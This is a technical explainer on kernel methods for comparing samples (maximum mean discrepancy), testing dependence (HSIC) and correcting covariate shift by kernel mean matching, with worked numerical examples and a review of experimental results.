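# Kernel Methods from the Max Planck Institutes in Tübingen for Comparing Samples, Testing Dependence and Correcting Covariate Shift

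## How a kernel turns two samples into a distance

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and anyone with a sample from each can estimate it. It is one of three related statistical tools that researchers at the Max Planck Institutes in Tübingen, Germany, and their collaborators published between 2005 and 2012. The tools address a common situation in which a model trained on one sample is used on another, perhaps from a different hospital or year. Whoever is responsible for the model has to find out whether the two samples differ, how they differ, and whether the difference can be remedied.

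*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures whether two variables are related. A year later, *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) proposed kernel mean matching, which weights the training points so that they resemble the new data. Both papers list the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics as an affiliation, and the 2006 paper also had co-authors in Waterloo, Canberra and Munich. The MMD went through several versions. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2008) still lists Biological Cybernetics. The final article, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), lists the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, at the same street address,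 and its other co-authors include one in Beijing and one at Yahoo.

### What can differ between two samples

Here x is the input a model receives and y is the output it should predict. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of x and y in the training data and their joint distribution when the model is used. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) uses the same definition. Narrower terms refer to changes in a particular part of the joint distribution.

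In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In label shift, the proportions of the outputs change, but the distribution of inputs for a given output stays the same. Huang and colleagues deliberately created label shift in a set of breast-tumour records by keeping each benign case with probability 0.1 and each malignant case with probability 0.9. The remaining possibility, often called concept shift, is that the relation between input and output changes, so the same input now calls for a different output.

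Real data can contain more than one kind of shift. Huang and colleagues give the example of building a diagnostic model for breast cancer from screening records. Most women who attend screening are middle-aged, and most have probably attended in the previous three years. Their ages are unrepresentative, which is a covariate shift. The records also contain very few cancers, because earlier tests have already found many of them, so a woman in the sample is less likely to be ill than a woman of the same age outside it. This changes the relation of y to x. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too narrow an assumption for common tasks. It also lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift.

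New data usually arrive without their outputs, so people compare the inputs, which can reveal only a change in the distribution of x. Label shift usually causes such a change, because a different mix of outputs brings a different mix of inputs. If only the relation of y to x changes, the distribution of x stays the same, and no test on the inputs can detect the change.

### Kernels, features and mean embeddings

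A kernel lets us compare two samples on a very large, even infinite, collection of averages without calculating each one. Many averages are needed because samples with the same mean can differ in spread. Comparing the average squares as well reveals a difference in spread, but samples that match on both can still differ in skewness or higher moments.

A kernel is a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two data points are and equals an inner product of their features:

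k(a, b) = ⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩

Here φ turns a point into a list of features, and the inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a point (x₁, x₂) has the features x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. The points a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1) then have the features (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), whose inner product is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The ordinary inner product of a and b is 5, and 5² is also 25. So we can use the kernel ⟨a, b⟩² to get the inner product of the features without computing the features themselves.

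With three features that saves little. With the Gaussian kernel it is the whole point, because the features are infinite in number:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

The value is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. Any symmetric function can be a kernel if it is positive definite, meaning that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of points is at least 0 for any numbers cᵢ. This condition guarantees that suitable features exist. It also allows kernels on strings and graphs, which can't be averaged in the usual sense.

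The feature space of a kernel is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose members are functions on the data. The features of a point a are the function k(a, ·), which returns the similarity of a to any point. For every function f in the space, f(a) = ⟨f, k(a, ·)⟩, so evaluating f at a point means taking an inner product. The MMD depends on this property, called the reproducing property.

The mean embedding of a distribution P is its average feature vector, μ(P) = E k(x, ·), where E is the average over draws of x from P. For a sample, it is the average over the sample points. With a Gaussian kernel on the real line, the embedding of a sample is the average of bell-shaped curves, one centered on each data point.

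That looks a lot like a density estimate, and Gretton and colleagues show that an older test, which compares smoothed density estimates, is a special case of theirs. Unlike the older test, the kernel method doesn't need the bumps to converge to the true density, which is the hard part in many dimensions. The error of a kernel density estimate shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d)) for n points in d dimensions, so in a hundred dimensions it barely shrinks. The error of an estimated MMD shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, proved that no estimator has a better worst-case rate, under mild conditions on the kernel.

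### From averages to a distance

Gretton and colleagues define the MMD without mentioning embeddings. Choose a function f, average it over P, average it over Q, and subtract. Then look for the f that makes the difference largest:

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of E f(x) − E f(y), with x from P, y from Q and f from a chosen class

The distance depends on the class of functions from which f is chosen. If the class contains all bounded continuous functions, then for any two finite samples with no point in common, some f is high on every point of one and low on every point of the other, even when both samples came from the same distribution. If the class contains too few functions, the distance misses real differences. Without a limit on the size of f, multiplying f by a thousand would also multiply the difference by a thousand. Gretton and colleagues use the unit ball of an RKHS, the set of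 functions in it whose norm is at most 1, which keeps f both small and smooth.

With this class the search for the best f has an exact solution:

1. By the reproducing property, f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. Averaging over P gives E f(x) = ⟨f, μ(P)⟩, since the average of inner products with f is the inner product of f with the average.
2. The same holds for Q, so the difference in averages is ⟨f, μ(P) − μ(Q)⟩.
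3. An inner product between a fixed vector and a vector of length at most 1 is largest when the two point the same way, and it then equals the length of the fixed vector. Hence MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖, the distance between the mean embeddings.
4. Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives ⟨μ(P), μ(P)⟩ − 2⟨μ(P), μ(Q)⟩ + ⟨μ(Q), μ(Q)⟩.
5. An inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products over all pairs, and each of those is a kernel value.

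The result is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′)

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ independent draws from Q. In words: the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. The infinite list of features has dropped out.

### Two estimates and an example by hand

There are two common ways to estimate this from m points of one sample and n of the other. The biased estimate averages over all pairs within each sample, including each point paired with itself. With a Gaussian kernel, these self-pairs have the highest possible similarity, 1, which pushes the estimate up. The unbiased estimate leaves them out and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead of m² and n². The term for pairs across the samples is the same in both. The computation for both grows with the square of the total number of points.

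Suppose the two samples are {0, 1} and {2, 3} and the kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2), the Gaussian with σ = 1. Points at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have similarities 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011.

- Within {0, 1}, the four ordered pairs have similarities 1, 1, 0.607 and 0.607, which average 0.803. Without the self-pairs the average is 0.607. The sample {2, 3} gives the same numbers.
- Across the samples, the pairs (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3) have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222.
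- The biased estimate of MMD² is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222, or 1.162 before rounding the parts. Its square root, 1.078, estimates the MMD itself.
- The unbiased estimate of MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.769.

The gap is large because the samples are tiny, and it shrinks as they grow. The unbiased estimate can be negative when the samples are alike. This is not an error, but one cannot take the square root of the estimate when it is negative.

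Software may also return a third number for this example. For samples of equal size, Gretton and colleagues give a slightly simpler unbiased formula that pairs the points in order and leaves out the similarity between the two points in each pair. It gives 0.595 when 0 is paired with 2 and 1 with 3, and 0.942 when 0 is paired with 3 and 1 with 2. The average of the two is again 0.769.

Papers define the width of a Gaussian kernel differently, so the same kernel can have different parameter values. The kernel in the example has σ = 1 in the notation of Muandet and colleagues. Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, writes the Gaussian as exp(−‖a − b‖²/λ²), which gives λ = √2, and Huang and colleagues write it as exp(−σ‖a − b‖²), which gives σ = 0.5. The width matters because, as Schrab shows, the unbiased estimate goes to 0 for both very narrow and very wide kernels,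 however different the distributions are. For very narrow kernels, the biased estimate goes to 1/m + 1/n, which is 1 in the example and depends only on the sample sizes.

The function f that has the largest difference in averages is called the witness function. Up to a scaling factor, its value at a point t is the average similarity of t to the first sample minus its average similarity to the second. In the example, this difference is 0.730 at 0, 0.432 at 1, zero at the midpoint 1.5, −0.432 at 2 and −0.730 at 3. It is positive where the first sample is denser and negative where the second is. The witness function therefore gives some indication of where two samples differ, which a single distance does not.

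The witness function can show how two distributions differ even when summary statistics such as the mean and variance do not. Gretton and colleagues compared a Gaussian distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, after giving both the same mean and variance. The witness function they computed from 20,000 samples was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. For images or text, the function can't be plotted this way, so one looks instead at the data points where its values are most extreme. Witness functions are still used to build tests. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, by Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, constructs new two-sample tests from the witness functions of other measures of difference.

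### When a distance of zero means equal distributions

Equal distributions always have an MMD of zero. An MMD of zero guarantees that the distributions are equal only if the kernel is characteristic, meaning that different distributions always have different mean embeddings. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic on ordinary numerical data.

*Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) lists kernels that fail to distinguish some different distributions. A constant kernel makes every distance zero. With the plain inner product as the kernel, the MMD is only the distance between the two means. The failure of the degree-two polynomial kernel (1 + ab)² is less obvious. On single numbers its features are 1, √2·a and a², so the squared MMD is twice the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in average squares. Let P take the values −1 and 1 with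 equal probability, and let Q take the values −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their distance under this kernel is zero, whereas the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an MMD² of 0.148.

Muandet and colleagues explain the difference through frequencies. Every distribution has a characteristic function, a kind of Fourier transform, that determines it completely. For a kernel that depends only on a − b, the squared MMD is a weighted total of the squared differences between the two distributions' characteristic functions, and the kernel sets the weight of each frequency. The Gaussian kernel gives every frequency some weight, so a difference at any frequency makes the distance positive. But the weights fall off fast at high frequencies, so two distributions that differ only in fine detail have a positive distance that may be far too small to detect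 in a sample.

### The vocabulary of testing

All of that concerns the true distributions. Estimates from samples are another matter, since two samples from one distribution will almost never have identical embeddings. Deciding whether an estimate is too large to be chance is the job of a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and the test rejects it when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The level of the test is the highest probability of a false alarm that its user will accept, often 5 per cent. Its power is the probability of detecting a real difference. (The sentence on power in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* describes the probability of missing one, which is a slip.)

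A test has power against a particular difference at a particular sample size, and no test is guaranteed to have it in general. Gretton and colleagues show this by taking m² draws from a distribution P and letting Q be the distribution of a value picked at random from those draws. If P is continuous, Q differs from P. Yet more than half the time, m draws from Q are all different values, which makes them indistinguishable from an ordinary sample from P.

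A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of an estimate at least as large as the one observed. A permutation test calculates it by recomputing the estimate for different divisions of the pooled points into two groups, all of which are equally likely if both samples come from one distribution. The four points of the example allow six labelled divisions. The biased estimate is 1.162 for {0, 1} against {2, 3}, 0.567 for {0, 3} against {1, 2}, and 0.220 for {0, 2} against {1, 3}. Each value occurs twice because swapping the group labels doesn't change the estimate. Two of the six divisions give the observed 1.162, so the p-value is 1/3. With so few points, no test of this kind could reject at the 5 per cent level, even though the samples do not overlap. With four points in each group there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/70, about 0.029.

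## Testing whether two samples differ and whether two variables are dependent

In practice, a permutation test with the MMD takes five steps:

1. Choose a kernel and, if it is Gaussian, a width.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of points in the pooled sample. The resulting table is the kernel matrix.
3. Compute the estimate of MMD² from the table.
4. Shuffle the group labels and compute the estimate again, B times in all. The similarities stay the same, so each repeat only adds up the same table in a different way.
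5. Count the shuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the original. If there are T of them, the p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1). Reject the null hypothesis if this is no larger than the level.

The added 1s count the original labelling as one of the shuffles. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) point out in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that the test needs them to keep the false alarm rate at the chosen level. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For very small samples the minimum is higher, such as the 1/3 found earlier for {0, 1} and {2, 3}.

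Shuffling keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size and any kernel, provided that the points are independent draws and nobody used the labels to choose the kernel. A bad kernel reduces the test's power.

### Fixed thresholds and what they cost

Gretton and colleagues also derived a threshold that needs no shuffling. For two samples of m points each and a kernel with values between 0 and K, the test at level α rejects when the biased estimate of the MMD (not of its square) reaches

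√(2K/m) · (1 + √(2 log(1/α)))

With K = 1, m = 250 and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.31. It is very conservative because it has to hold for any distributions. For the four-point example, the formula gives a threshold of 3.45, although an MMD with a Gaussian kernel can never exceed √2, about 1.41. With that kernel, the test therefore can't reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level with fewer than 12 points per sample. A second formula, for the unbiased estimate of MMD², is even more conservative. At m = 250 its threshold is 0.44, compared with 0.095 for the square of the first threshold.

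The 2012 experiments on data integration compared tests for deciding whether two data sets are similar enough to merge. Gretton and colleagues drew pairs of samples from data sets that differed, such as gene-activity measurements (microarrays) from normal and tumour tissue, and counted how often each test missed the difference at the 5 per cent level.

| Data (points per sample; dimensions) | MMD, resampling | MMD, fixed threshold | t-test | Friedman–Rafsky runs test |
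|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recordings I (4,000; 63) | 0.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural recordings II (1,000; 100) | 3.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Normal and tumour tissue (25; 12,600) | 1.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.8% |
| Cancer subtypes (25; 2,118) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

With 25 microarrays per sample and 12,600 genes, the resampling test missed the difference between normal and tumour tissue 1 per cent of the time, while both fixed thresholds missed it every time. The fixed threshold for the unbiased estimate, which the table omits, missed every difference in all four data sets. At these sample sizes, a failure to reject with a fixed threshold is therefore almost no evidence that the two distributions are the same.

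The Friedman–Rafsky runs test did about as well as the MMD here. It joins the pooled points into a tree with the smallest total length and counts the branches that connect the two samples. On the cancer subtypes, when both samples came from the same set, the MMD test with resampling rejected the hypothesis that they matched only 0.9 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Fitting a curve to the moments of the null distribution raised this to 3.6 per cent but took more computation.

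For large data sets, Gretton and colleagues suggest running a t-test first, which compares only means, and using the MMD only if the t-test finds no difference. This saves computation, but if each test is run at the 5 per cent level, the overall false-alarm rate can approach 10 per cent. Each test should therefore be run at 2.5 per cent to keep the overall rate within 5 per cent.

### Why no sample size is large enough for every difference

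If Q picks at random from m² earlier draws of P, a test at the 5 per cent level given m draws from Q can detect the difference at most about 42 per cent of the time for large m, averaged over the possible sets of earlier draws. The chance that the m draws contain no repeats is (1 − 1/m²)(1 − 2/m²)…(1 − (m − 1)/m²), which is about 0.61 for large m. Without repeats, the test rejects at most 5 per cent of the time, as it would for a sample from P. Even a test that caught every repeat would therefore detect Q with probability at most about 0.39 + 0.05 × 0.61. If Q picks from m³ draws instead, repeats are rare, and for m = 100 the limit falls to about 5.5 per cent.

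The Q in this example is contrived, but anyone who wants a guarantee of power has to say what kind of difference they expect.

### Choosing the width of the kernel

Choosing a kernel width in effect means making an assumption about that expected difference. With a tiny width, the biased estimate depends only on the sample sizes, so all labellings give the same value, the p-value is 1, and the test has no power.

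A very large width σ makes the test miss differences in spread. The Gaussian kernel then reduces to a squared distance between points, as *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) shows with a Taylor expansion. The estimate becomes roughly the squared difference in means divided by σ². For {0, 1} and {2, 3} with σ = 10, this approximation gives 4/100, and the exact value is 0.039. A permutation test can still work with values this small, because the shuffled values shrink too, but it now compares only means.

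The usual compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The distances in the example are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so σ = 1.5. The biased estimate of MMD² falls from 1.162 at σ = 1 to 0.922 at σ = 1.5, but the p-value is 1/3 in both cases. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that MMD² values are not comparable across kernels, and instead compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests.

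The median distance does not depend on the labels, so it is safe to compute it on the data being tested. Gretton and colleagues checked this on neural recordings by setting the kernel width on a separate tenth of the data, and the results did not change substantially.

The heuristic is based on the overall scale of the data, but the samples may differ at another scale. Even tests that try several widths can have trouble detecting such a difference. Ribero and colleagues found that no single test was best everywhere. The MMD did best on smooth ripples in a uniform distribution. Another experiment added a narrow bump to an exponential curve, as a new particle might produce in a physics experiment. The bump was 0.01 wide and held at most about 5 per cent of the data. The MMD had low power when the bump was small, and a modified version that gives more weight to fine detail did better throughout.

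### Learning the kernel from the data

Another approach is to use the data to choose the kernel. For large samples, the power of an MMD test depends mainly on the ratio MMD²/σ, where σ is now the sampling spread of the estimate, not a width. One can split the data, pick the kernel with the largest estimated ratio on one part, and run the test on the other. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends this rule to samples of different sizes.

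Splitting the data, so that one part is used to choose the kernel and the rest to run the test, leaves fewer points for the test. But if the same points are used for both, the ordinary threshold no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate, because the chosen kernel partly fits the noise in those points. Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, showed how to raise the threshold to account for this. In their experiments, the corrected test was at least as powerful as data splitting at every split proportion they tried.

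One of those experiments compared two distributions with the same first three moments, using polynomial kernels of increasing order. Only the fourth-order kernel carries any information about the difference. With the first three kernels, the valid tests rejected 5 per cent of the time, the correct rate when the kernels can't distinguish the distributions, while the naive test rejected more often. Adding the fourth kernel improved every method, but adding an uninformative fifth worsened the results, so a longer list of candidate kernels can make a test less effective.

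The correction works only for estimates that follow a normal distribution under the null hypothesis. The standard MMD estimate does not, so Kübler and colleagues used a noisier version that takes less computation because it uses each point only once. For the standard estimate, the alternative to splitting the data is to repeat the entire kernel selection for every shuffle, which is valid but slow.

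Two later papers from Tübingen keep the split but make better use of it. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) observed that the usual procedure uses the training half only to choose a kernel and discards the rest of its information. They instead learn the witness function itself on that half, then compare its average on the two held-out samples. In their experiments, this matched or beat the MMD and other modern tests.

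*AutoML Two-Sample Test* presents a test that needs no kernel. The user labels one sample 1 and the other 0, then trains any regression model to predict the label by minimizing squared error. Kübler and colleagues proved that the function with the smallest squared error also has the largest signal-to-noise ratio, and so the greatest power for large samples. Users can therefore build the test with off-the-shelf software, and the points with the highest and lowest predictions show where the samples differ. Kübler and colleagues recommend a t-test instead when the user knows that the data are normal and can differ only in mean.

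One can also avoid splitting the data by running the test with many kernels and combining the results under a corrected threshold. Ribero and colleagues combined different measures of difference in this way, and their combined test came second only to the MMD on the smooth ripples. Other work reduces the computation that shuffling requires. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee, 2025) rearranges the MMD into a statistic that follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis for large samples, so the threshold comes from a table. The resulting test has slightly less power.

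The median heuristic with shuffling is still a reasonable start for someone who has a few hundred points and no particular difference in mind. A learned test makes more sense when there is plenty of data and the difference may be subtle.

### The dispute over high dimensions

Gretton and colleagues tested pairs of Gaussian distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions with 250 points per sample. When the means differed, the MMD with a fitted threshold performed about as well as the t-test in low dimensions and better than every other test in high dimensions. When the variances differed, its performance improved with dimension. These results, and the fact that the estimation error does not depend on dimension, encouraged the belief that high dimension does little to weaken kernel tests.

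Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues disagreed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014; the published 2015 version lists Ramdas first). An estimate can be accurate to within 0.01 in any dimension and still be useless for testing if the true value is 0.001. They also objected to the choice of examples. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian and Q is the same Gaussian shifted. If the shift is (1, 0, …, 0), the difference stays fixed as irrelevant coordinates are added, but if it is (1, 1, …, 1), each new coordinate adds evidence that P and Q differ.

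For a fair comparison, they propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant as the dimension grows. This divergence measures how much evidence an average observation gives for one distribution over the other when both are known. It stays at 1/2 for the first shift and grows to d/2 for the second. In fair comparisons, the power of the MMD fell with dimension at every width they tried.

For Gaussians with a shifted mean and variance 1 in each coordinate, they derived the approximation

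MMD² ≈ ‖shift‖² / (σ² (1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1))

where σ is again the kernel width. The median distance is close to √(2d), which for a shift of length 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.028 in ten dimensions and 0.0003 in a thousand. A smaller MMD² does not by itself mean less power, because the noise shrinks as well. Here, though, the noise shrinks only as 1/√d and the signal as 1/d, so the test does lose ground.

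The median heuristic gave the best power in this Gaussian case. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, it made the MMD exponentially small in the dimension d, and much larger widths worked better.

It is less clear whether the 2012 experiment on means was unfair. Reddi and colleagues report, from personal communication, that it shifted every coordinate. But the 2012 article describes a set range of distances between the means, from 0.05 to 50, which would keep the divergence fixed for each distance. The article also averages the results over that range, which includes many easy cases, so a loss of power at small distances would lower the average only slowly. In the experiment on variances, every coordinate differed, so the problem did get easier as dimensions were added.

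The objection therefore holds for differences confined to a few coordinates. If only one measurement in a thousand changes, a test on all thousand may miss a difference that a test on that one would find. Extra dimensions can help when a change affects most coordinates, as a new scanner might affect most pixels.

### From two samples to two variables

The test based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses a single sample of m pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its null hypothesis is that x and y are independent.

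Ordinary covariance detects only straight-line relations. If x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and y = x², then x determines y completely, yet their covariance is zero. HSIC uses the covariance between every feature of x and every feature of y. The cross-covariance operator C contains all of these covariances. For any functions f and g in the two feature spaces, ⟨f, Cg⟩ is the covariance of f(x) and g(y). HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of C, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if x and y are independent.

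As with the MMD, kernels make the infinite sum computable. The 2005 paper on Hilbert-Schmidt norms estimates HSIC by

(m − 1)⁻² tr(KHLH)

- K is the m × m table of similarities between the x values, with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ).
- L is the corresponding table for the y values, which can have a kernel of their own.
- H is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry. Multiplying by it subtracts averages, as one does for an ordinary covariance.
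- tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

If each kernel is the product of its two inputs, the formula gives the squared sample covariance, which is 0 for the three points above. With Gaussian kernels of width 1, it gives 0.031.

Gretton and colleagues show that HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of x and y and the product of their separate distributions, when the kernel on pairs is k(x, x′) times l(y, y′), where l is the kernel for y. Independence means that the joint distribution equals this product.

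Asking whether two samples differ is the same as asking whether a point depends on the group it came from. In the four-point example, the x values are the pooled points 0, 1, 2 and 3, y is the group each came from, and the similarity of two labels is 1 if they match and 0 if not. For groups of equal size, m⁻² tr(KHLH) is one eighth of the biased MMD², here 1.162/8 = 0.145. Dividing by (m − 1)² instead gives 0.258, so it helps to check which version a program returns.

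The permutation test also works for dependence. It keeps the x values in place, shuffles the y values, and recomputes the statistic. Shuffling breaks any relation between x and y but leaves each variable's distribution unchanged.

### What HSIC has been good for

The 2005 paper had no significance test and used HSIC for source separation. In this problem, several microphones each record a mixture of signals, such as voices in a room, and the task is to find combinations of the recordings that are as independent as possible, which the paper did by minimising HSIC. On artificial mixtures, HSIC with a Laplace kernel was best or joint best in six of seven settings. Two existing methods, RADICAL and the kernel generalised variance, did better in the setting with the least data, which had two signals and 250 observations.

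Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues turned HSIC into a statistical test in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (2007). They approximated the null distribution with a gamma distribution, which avoids repeatedly shuffling the data, and applied the test to passages of Canadian parliamentary debates and their French translations. Ordinary covariance is not defined for text, but HSIC can be computed using a kernel on strings.

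High dimensions weaken these tests as well. Reddi and colleagues found that distance correlation, a close relative of HSIC, loses power as the dimension grows if the number of related coordinates stays fixed. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a worse case, in which a test based on distance correlation has only trivial power when the relation is nonlinear and no coordinate of x is correlated with any coordinate of y. People choose such methods over ordinary correlation to detect this kind of relation.

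A test of dependence does not show cause. If x and y are dependent, x may influence y, y may influence x, or something else may influence both. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery with Additive Noise Models* (2008), used HSIC to choose between the first two by assuming that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Their method fits a curve predicting y from x, tests whether the errors are independent of x, and then repeats this with the variables exchanged. For the Old Faithful geyser, the errors looked independent when the length of an eruption was used to predict the wait until the next one, but not when the wait was used to predict the length. The inferred direction depends on the assumption as much as on the test. If the relation is a straight line and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian, both directions fit equally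 well, and a hidden common cause can lead to a wrong conclusion.

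## Reweighting training data to match new data

A two-sample test can show that new data differ from the training data, but it does not correct the model. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of output to input does not. One can often correct for this without any outputs from the new data, by giving more weight to training points whose inputs are more common in the new data than in the training data.

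### Why weighting works

Let p(x) be the density of the inputs in the training data and p′(x) their density in the new data. The loss ℓ(x, y) is the penalty for the model's error on one point. The weighting formula takes three steps:

1. The average loss on new data is the total of p′(x) · p(y|x) · ℓ(x, y) over all x and y. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same as in training.
2. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns each term into p(x) · p(y|x) · [p′(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x, y).
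3. This total is an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by β(x) = p′(x)/p(x).

The ratio β(x) is the importance weight. The second step fails if p(x) is zero where p′(x) is not, so the training data must cover every region where new data can fall.

The weights can be calculated by estimating both densities and dividing, but the division magnifies errors in the estimates. Suppose the true density at some point is 0.02 in the new data and 0.01 in the training data, so the weight should be 2. If the estimate of the training density is too low by 0.008, the weight becomes 10. Huang and colleagues also point out that the task doesn't require estimating both densities in full, since only the weights at the training points matter.

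### The quadratic program

Kernel mean matching (KMM) chooses the weights directly, making the weighted average of the training points' feature vectors (their weighted mean embedding) as close as possible to the mean embedding of the new data. Huang and colleagues proved that if both distributions are known exactly and the kernel is rich enough, as the Gaussian is, only the true ratios give a perfect match.

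With m training points xᵢ and m′ new points x′ⱼ, the squared distance between the two averages is (βᵀKβ − 2κᵀβ)/m² plus a constant. Multiplying by m²/2 and dropping the constant gives the program:

minimise ½βᵀKβ − κᵀβ, with 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B for every i and |Σβᵢ − m| ≤ mε

- β is the list of weights.
- K is the kernel matrix of the training points. Its term grows when similar points all have large weights, so a crowded region gets less weight per point.
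- κᵢ is m times the average similarity of training point i to the new points. A point that resembles many new points has a high κᵢ and tends to get a large weight.
- B is the largest weight allowed.
- ε is how far the average weight may be from 1.

The program is convex, so standard solvers find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

Any learning method that adds up losses can use the weights. Weighted regression minimises Σβᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² plus a penalty λ‖f‖² on the complexity of f. In kernel regression, this is equivalent to dividing λ by βᵢ at each point, so the fit follows heavily weighted points more closely. A support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between two classes, penalises each point by C times the amount by which it violates the margin. With weights, C becomes Cβᵢ.

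### An example with two groups

Suppose the training data contain 80 young and 20 old patients, while the new data are half young and half old. Let the kernel be 1 for two patients in the same group and 0 otherwise. Then βᵀKβ is the squared total weight of the young patients plus the squared total weight of the old patients, and every κᵢ is 50. The objective is smallest when each group has a total weight of 50. If the patients in each group share that weight equally, each young patient gets 50/80 = 0.625 and each old patient gets 50/20 = 2.5.

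If a model is wrong for 10 per cent of young patients and 30 per cent of old ones, its unweighted error on the training sample is 14 per cent and its weighted error is 20 per cent, which is the correct figure for the new data.

This correction makes the estimate less precise, because 20 patients now carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σβ)²/Σβ², is the number of equally weighted points that would give an equally precise average, if the losses vary by the same amount everywhere. Here it is 100²/(80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64, so weighting reduces precision as much as discarding 36 of the 100 patients would.

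A lower cap recovers some of this precision. With B = 2 and an average weight of exactly 1, old patients get a weight of 2 and young patients 0.75. The effective sample size rises to 80, which reduces the variance by a fifth. But young patients now make up 60 per cent of the weighted sample and old patients 40 per cent, which biases the estimated error down from 20 per cent to 18.

Medical statisticians use similar weights to make groups of patients comparable. *Distributional Balancing with Machine Learning for Clinical Trial Augmentation Using Real-World Data* (2026) weights possible control patients to minimise their MMD from a trial's treated group. *Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data* (2025) adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours a larger effective sample size when the total weight is fixed.

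### The 2006 experiments

Huang and colleagues first tested KMM on an artificial regression. The outputs followed y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the model was a straight line, which can't fit that curve. Training inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and new inputs from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The best line has a slope of 0.5 for the training distribution and −0.73 for the new one. Over 100 trials with 100 training and 100 new points each, KMM's weights gave better predictions on the new data than those from an earlier method, and better even than the true density ratio.

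Estimated weights can beat the true ones because KMM corrects the sample at hand, whereas the true weights are right on average over all possible samples. If the example had happened to include 85 young and 15 old patients, the true weights of 0.625 and 2.5 would give shares of 59 and 41 per cent, while KMM would still give 50 per cent each.

The next experiments used 699 breast-tumour records and three kinds of biased selection:

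- **One feature at a time.** Records with a value above 5 entered the training set with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. KMM beat the unweighted classifier for each of the nine features and matched or beat the true weights.
- **All features together.** Records far from the average were less likely to be selected. The results were similar.
- **The diagnosis itself.** This is label shift, which breaks the assumption behind the method. KMM still reduced the error, and with large training sets it beat the true weights.

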